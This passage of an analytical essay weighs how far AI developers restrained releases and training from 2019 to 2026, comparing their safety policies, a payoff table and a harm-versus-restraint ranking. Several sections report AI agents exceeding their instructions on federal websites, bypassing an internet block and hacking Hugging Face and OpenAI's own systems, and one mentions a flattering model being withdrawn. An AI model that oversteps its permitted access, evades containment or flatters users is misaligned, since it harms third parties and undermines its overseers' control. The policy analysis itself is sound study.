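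OpenAI halted training again in September. On 25 September, it disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, they posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company decided to pause training within hours of this disclosure. But Radar Digital (2026), in *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, reported that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would mean that the pause began around 20 September, before the disclosure. It also gave a different cause for the pause, that experimental models had bypassed a block on internet access.

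The two pauses total 25 days. If a new model earned most of its profit in six months and the pauses delayed it by the full 25 days, OpenAI would lose about 14% of that period, a substantial sacrifice. The actual delay could have been shorter, because some work continued, or longer, because the largest run was still on hold in August.

Commercial interest could explain much of this. No company wants its models to break into its own systems, and OpenAI had just had to warn federal agencies about its agents' behaviour. Lawmakers were also pressing laboratories to slow down. Still, OpenAI could have tightened its security while training continued, as companies often do after a breach. By November it was treating staff use as a separate stage with its own risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely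 during staff use, and guarding against misuse after release.

### Companies that ask for limits

In autumn 2026 the leading laboratories asked for rules that would bind them all. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledged that laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that companies should slow down together. Amodei wrote that coordination would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

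These statements come from people who know the pressures well, and they suggest that developers can't hold back much unless others do too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded with the obvious question of why companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

In a simple example, a laboratory that gives harm a weight of 0.5 has one competitor. If both race, each earns 50 and together they cause harm of 100. If only one slows down, it earns 20, the other earns 80 and the harm falls to 80. If both slow down, each earns 50 and the harm falls to 40.

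| | Competitor races | Competitor slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory races | 0 | 40 |
| Laboratory slows down | −20 | 30 |

The laboratory does better by racing, whatever its competitor does, but it would prefer a rule that slows both, because that would raise its payoff from 0 to 30. It can sincerely ask for the rule while racing. However, a laboratory that cared about nobody else might ask for the same rule if it expected the rule to keep out new competitors and raise its profit from 50 to 60.

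The second possibility is what critics call regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that companies might want rules to protect their market position and block newcomers. Sacks went further, suggesting that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had set off the new push for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

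The details of the proposals are better evidence of the companies' incentives than the fact that they made them. Lehane wanted the requirements to apply only to a handful of rich laboratories, not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. The requirements therefore seem unlikely to be meant to keep small competitors out, though they could still burden a laboratory just behind the leaders. He also endorsed four Californian bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. The legislature had already passed all four, so endorsing them required little sacrifice from OpenAI.

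Developers may also have risked little by asking for national limits, because the government seemed unlikely to impose them. Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. In December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's latest proposals. But after the June order, no developer could rule out government intervention.

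Amodei has also argued that companies have room for some restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei says good practices spread because recruits choose the company that has them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in these practices. This mechanism works best for measures that recruits can see and competitors can copy cheaply. A long delay to a profitable model is expensive and hard to copy, which may be why he also wants legislation.

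In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly by making competitors adopt testing it already does. He especially distrusts the plan to place outside evaluators inside laboratories. He argues that evaluators who are paid well by a laboratory's funders will depend on the people they are checking, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors can do similar work because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines.

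Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce regulations more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Liability would make developers bear more of that harm without letting them choose which safeguards count. The measures Lehane proposed for OpenAI do not include liability.

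## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Between 2019 and 2026, AI developers held back a text generator, chatbots, cloned voices, model weights and their own training runs, for periods ranging from about a week to several years. The table leaves out hurried releases such as Grok's image editor, where the developer held nothing back.

| Case | Held back | How long | Cost to the developer | Who would bear the harm | Rival substitute | What ended the restraint |
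|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full weights | 264 days | Little money, some goodwill | Readers of spam and fake news | Rough copy after six months | OpenAI's own schedule |
| Google's chatbot, 2020–23 | Public access | About three years | Staff, then its lead | Misinformed users | None until ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Public access | Six months or more | Perhaps billions, in hindsight | Everyone, through a race | None until ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
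| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, except for researchers | About a week | Almost nothing | Targets of spam and fraud | None for about three months | A leak |
| Voicebox, 2023 | Weights and code | No end on record | Almost nothing | People impersonated or deceived | Open model within 16 months | – |
| Voice Engine, 2024–25 | Voices copied from recordings | 21 months, then partly | Some extra sales | People impersonated or deceived | Several from the start | Demand from businesses |
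| gpt-oss, 2025 | Weights | About three weeks | Very little | Victims of weapons or hacking | Chinese open models | Completed tests |
| Muse Spark, 2026 | Weights | About six months | Little | Targets of misuse | Hosted models | Safety work, or a stronger model to sell |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | General access | 63 days | Unknown, perhaps large | Users of vulnerable software | GPT-5.5 in part, after 16 days | Filters in Fable 5 |
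| Fable 5, 2026 | All access, by government order | 19 days | Lost sales | Users of vulnerable software | GPT-5.5 in part | Government approval |
| OpenAI's newest models, 2026 | Parts of their training | 25 days in two pauses | Research time | Companies the models might attack | – | New controls |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Some hacking ability | Permanently | Very little | Targets of hacking | Hosted models | – |

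### The five questions across the cases

Developers mostly had little to lose when they held back for a long time. Google kept its chatbot from the public for about three years while the delay protected its search advertising, and Meta had no voice-cloning product to sell. Developers probably gave up much more by withholding Mythos Preview, which lasted 63 days, and by pausing training, which lasted 25. The first Claude may be an exception, but Anthropic couldn't have known in 2022 how much it stood to lose.

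OpenAI has since said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). But it was also arguing for rules that would bind its rivals, which gave it a reason to stress the sacrifice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that before the August pause, the models had hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. After that, even a company that cared only about its own liability would have had to stop and repair its controls.

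Commercial interest, including fear for reputation, can alone explain about half the cases. It explains Google's chatbot, Voicebox, Voice Engine and Muse Spark well, but GPT-2, gpt-oss and Mythos Preview less well, mainly because of what the developers did while they waited. A delay on its own is poor evidence of concern for others, since a company can delay a model by doing nothing. But OpenAI paid for surveys and detection research in 2019 and trained a hostile version of its own model in 2025, and Anthropic reported thousands of flaws to people who would never be its customers.

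In most of these cases, the harm would have been to people who weren't using the model. The main exception is Google's chatbot, which would have given wrong answers to Google's own users, and Google held it back longer than almost anything else in the table. The hurried releases differ in a similar way. OpenAI corrected its flattering model, which affected the people using it, much faster than X restricted Grok's image editor, which affected other people.

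Developers usually stopped holding a model back if a rival's release threatened their main income or their chance of raising money. Google and Anthropic both did so after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI kept to its GPT-2 schedule after others had copied the model, and it still restricted Voice Engine long after startups had begun selling cloned voices, but it wasn't losing much in either case. Mythos Preview is the best counterexample, because Anthropic waited another 47 days even though GPT-5.5 competed for the same customers.

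Developers with different stakes often acted differently, most clearly over cloned voices. But in 2022 Google, which had a huge business to protect, and Anthropic, which had almost none, both kept their chatbots private. If Google had done so out of fear for its advertising and Anthropic out of fear of a race, their decisions would have looked the same to the public. So when companies make the same decision, it is weaker evidence that they share a view of the danger than it first appears.

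### Ranking harm against restraint

The table below ranks ten decisions by expected harm and by strength of restraint. If caution were proportional to risk, developers would have restrained the most dangerous models most. Expected harm means the damage to other people that informed observers could have foreseen from an immediate release, in the form the developer was considering. Strength of restraint combines how few outsiders could use the model, for how long, and how seriously the developer tested it first. Both rankings are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could move most entries by a place or two.

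| Decision | Expected harm (1 = greatest) | Restraint (1 = strongest) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 1 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | 2 | 6 |
| Grok's image editor, 2025 | 3 | 10 |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | 4 | 5 |
| Voice Engine, 2024 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 8 | 9 |
| Google's chatbot, 2020 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 10 | 4 |

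A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match completely, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. For caution and harm in these ten cases, it is −0.10. Swapping Kimi K3 and Grok in the harm column changes it only to −0.15, but leaving out Google's chatbot and Grok's editor raises it to 0.43. With ten cases, it would have to reach about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The cases show no sign that caution closely matches harm, but there are too few of them to rule out a relationship.

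The two decisions that lower the figure were opposite mistakes, since Google was far more cautious than the danger warranted and xAI was far less cautious than it should have been. GPT-2 also seems to have been restricted too much, but in 2019 nobody had experience with such models and waiting had little downside, so the error, if it was one, is easy to forgive. Kimi K3 seems to have been restricted too little, because the stronger models already on the market had working safeguards and stayed on their developers' servers.

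Voice Engine and gpt-oss both move down the ranking if it counts only the harm a release would add, because substitutes for both already existed. OpenAI's restraint over Voice Engine then looks strong compared with the small harm it could prevent.

How much a developer stood to lose by waiting seems to predict restraint better than potential harm does. Of the four decisions that showed the most restraint, only the one on Mythos Preview clearly meant giving up sales that mattered to the company. In the four that showed the least, waiting would have delayed something that brought in users or helped to set a standard. But the people judging what each developer stood to lose also know how each case turned out, which may make this pattern look neater than it was.

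### What safety policies allow when a rival is less careful

Companies also publish rules for future decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies on severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta take other developers' models into account in their policies, though in different ways.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of protection. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Separately, when OpenAI decides whether any model's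 safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists conditions immediately after that statement, and they are demanding if OpenAI applies them honestly. Their effect depends on whether people who want to misuse a model look for the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and a rival's stop 60%. If 1,000 attempts divide equally between the two models, 225 succeed. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards to 61%, still above the rival's, 395 succeed. But if every misuser already goes to the weaker model, 400 succeed either way. Casual misusers mostly use whatever model they already have, so a company with hundreds of millions of users would find it hard to meet the condition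 about overall risk.

Anthropic changed its position more openly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

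The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

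When a close competitor is careless, Anthropic doesn't commit to pausing, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the situations it lists. Its reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may well be true, but Anthropic's firm promise to pause then doesn't apply in the kind of race where outsiders would most want it.

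Google DeepMind's policy has moved slightly the other way. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The same passage in the April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework* omits those words, but the company still argues that some protections will reduce risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones.

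Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, as under the earlier *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, staff begin planning a model by choosing a reference class of comparable models, including other companies' models. This can help them predict dangers, but it can also make each new model look normal beside the last one. The same weakness is visible in the staged release of GPT-2 and in successive open-weight releases.

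### Whether developers keep their promises

Comparing companies' policies doesn't show whether the companies follow them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't show this either, because it measures how much developers disclose, and a company can disclose a great deal while breaking a promise or keep one without telling anyone.

In these cases, developers kept promises to release models more reliably than promises to report on safety or restrict use. OpenAI released gpt-oss within the year it had promised, Moonshot released K3's weights on the announced day, and Meta eventually released an open version of Muse Spark. Google and xAI had both signed the Seoul commitments, but Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after release, and xAI launched Grok 4 without a report. Sexualised images made with Grok were still on X five months after the company announced its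 restrictions. Six promises are too few to measure how reliably developers keep each kind, but a plausible reason for the difference is that people waiting for a product notice a missed date, while few customers notice a missing report.

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months. The company replaced it before ever having to pause while others went ahead, and says that situation has not yet arisen. The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, though nothing on record connects the two events. Six weeks later, in April, Anthropic withheld that model although no written rule required it to, which was more restraint than a reader would have predicted from the policy alone.

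The policy does provide for checks on whether Anthropic follows it. About once a year, the company must commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked. External reviewers of its risk reports can publish their criticisms. Anthropic grades its own progress on a separate list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Google DeepMind offers less outside scrutiny, according to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which found that the company still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

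### What researchers expected companies to do

In August and September 2025, before the decisions of 2026, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, most of them from frontier companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. On a looser question, 17 of the 25 said companies would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal or government use.

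Twelve interviewees mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors as a reason companies might withhold models. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or for its own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Only six mentioned security or the spread of dangerous abilities, and some of that concern was about competitors copying the model. On the other side, ten thought the need for revenue and investment would push companies to release models, and seven expected governments to step in.

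So these researchers expected companies to withhold a good deal, mostly for reasons other than public safety. If they were right, companies would keep their strongest models internal for reasons unrelated to how much harm a release would do. Withholding could even increase a danger many of them feared, that AI would speed up its own development where outsiders can't see it.

The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been more worried about the subject than those who declined. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to sort the answers into categories. Only one researcher defined the themes, so nobody measured whether a second person would have counted them the same way.

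Events so far best match the views of the six interviewees who gave mixed answers. One interviewee predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper versions made from it. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026 with Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, though it sold a limited version of the whole model rather than a smaller copy.

### The case that existing incentives suffice

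A large AI company has many reasons to be careful besides conscience. It can lose business customers, who tend to stay for years and have their own security departments. It can lose staff, who are scarce and often care about safety. A scandal can damage every product it sells. These pressures led Google to hold back its chatbot and OpenAI to hold back its cloned voices, and they probably helped OpenAI decide to withdraw its flattering model within days. They also made Google more cautious than the public needed it to be.

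Dangerous models also threaten the companies that build them. OpenAI's own models, for example, broke into its research systems. As models become able to do this kind of harm, the developer becomes one of the likely victims and so bears a larger share of the harm, even without new laws. OpenAI's two pauses in training fit this account well.

Outside pressure can build on voluntary restraint. GovAI notes that company safety policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Complaints like the one against Speechify may make sellers of risky products pay for harm to third parties. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed American developers that a frightening release can cost them weeks of sales.

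Developers have also shown restraint repeatedly, under different managers and in different markets, and their restraint was strict for the model ranked highest in potential for harm. No released model is known to have caused a catastrophe. Stronger rules could also do harm, since a requirement to withhold models can protect established companies and keep useful tools from defenders. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

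This evidence is limited because most of it comes from big companies with hosted products and from harms that make the news. Staff pressure can also work against caution, as it did when Google lost the two creators of its chatbot. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of how well developers handled their models from 2019 to 2025, because most of those models probably couldn't have caused one.

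### The case that they do not

The pressures on a company can favor allowing harm when its customers are satisfied and the victims are strangers. Grok's image editor is the clearest example. Voice-cloning services that relied on a tick box to prevent misuse made a similar but less conspicuous choice. In both cases, ways to prevent the harm were known and fairly cheap.

Competition weakens restraint even in companies that want it, as it did after ChatGPT's release. The main developers have since adopted policies that make their own restraint depend on what the others do. These companies benefit when people believe they can't slow down alone, but Anthropic gave up a pledge that had earned it considerable trust, which is some evidence that it was sincere. In November 2026 OpenAI asked for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not specify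 where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The least careful developer matters most in open-weight releases because nobody can take back published weights. Suppose that each of the twelve developers on METR's list has the same dangerous model and is 95% likely to keep the weights private. If they decide independently, there is a 46% chance that at least one publishes them. A dangerous model could therefore be released even if nearly all developers are cautious. Kimi K3's rapid release and the LLaMA leak support this argument, though neither model appears to have been dangerous enough to do severe damage.

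Developers also judge the risks of their own models. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends whether to deploy a model, and the company's leaders make the final decision. Developers also choose which dangers to track. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly for fear of machine-written disinformation. In its 2025 framework, it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it didn't fit the company's definition of one, and left it to usage rules and other measures. OpenAI didn't need outside approval for this change, which may have been sensible after six years' experience.

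Internal checks can shrink as a company grows. Anthropic used to promise that all staff with regular clearance could read its risk reports in full. Since July 2026 it has promised this to at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted copies to the rest, to protect sensitive information. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the same month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

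Rules that a company writes for itself can also fall behind its models. OpenAI had said it expected to update its framework before it had a model with Critical abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 18 August the company was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to that level in hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level and would need stronger safeguards. To its credit, OpenAI applied the label to a model it wanted to sell. But it was rewriting the rules while it had a product waiting for approval under them, and no company can be neutral in that position.

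This evidence has its own bias toward failures, because failures such as Grok's attract investigations, while a dangerous fault that a developer quietly fixes before launch goes unreported. The failures also don't show that incentives are the main problem in every case, since the attitudes of xAI's management explain part of what happened with Grok.

### How far the cases can be trusted

The table has only twelve cases, and four of them are OpenAI's. Even a random sample of that size would be too small for firm conclusions. If commercial interest alone explained eight of twelve randomly chosen decisions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. These cases are also not a random sample, since each became known through an announcement, a leak or a journalist.

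The companies have also changed greatly since their early decisions. OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell when it withheld GPT-2, and was preparing a share sale when it paused training in 2026. Anthropic had about 50 staff when it kept the first Claude private. Their early conduct is weak evidence of how either company will act when it has public shareholders, although some of the same people are still in charge.

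The main evidence about the companies' motives is their own statements, often made when they were selling a product or seeking regulation. These statements can be true, but a company with worse motives would have said much the same. Internal forecasts and minutes written before each decision would be far better evidence, but almost none are public.

Companies may have withheld other models without telling anyone, so the known cases may not be representative. If developers have shelved several dangerous models this way, the known cases understate their caution. Half the interviewees with a clear view instead expected developers to have mostly kept strong models for their own research. If so, the known cases understate how much of the withholding is commercial. Fuller disclosure of internal use would help to distinguish these possibilities.
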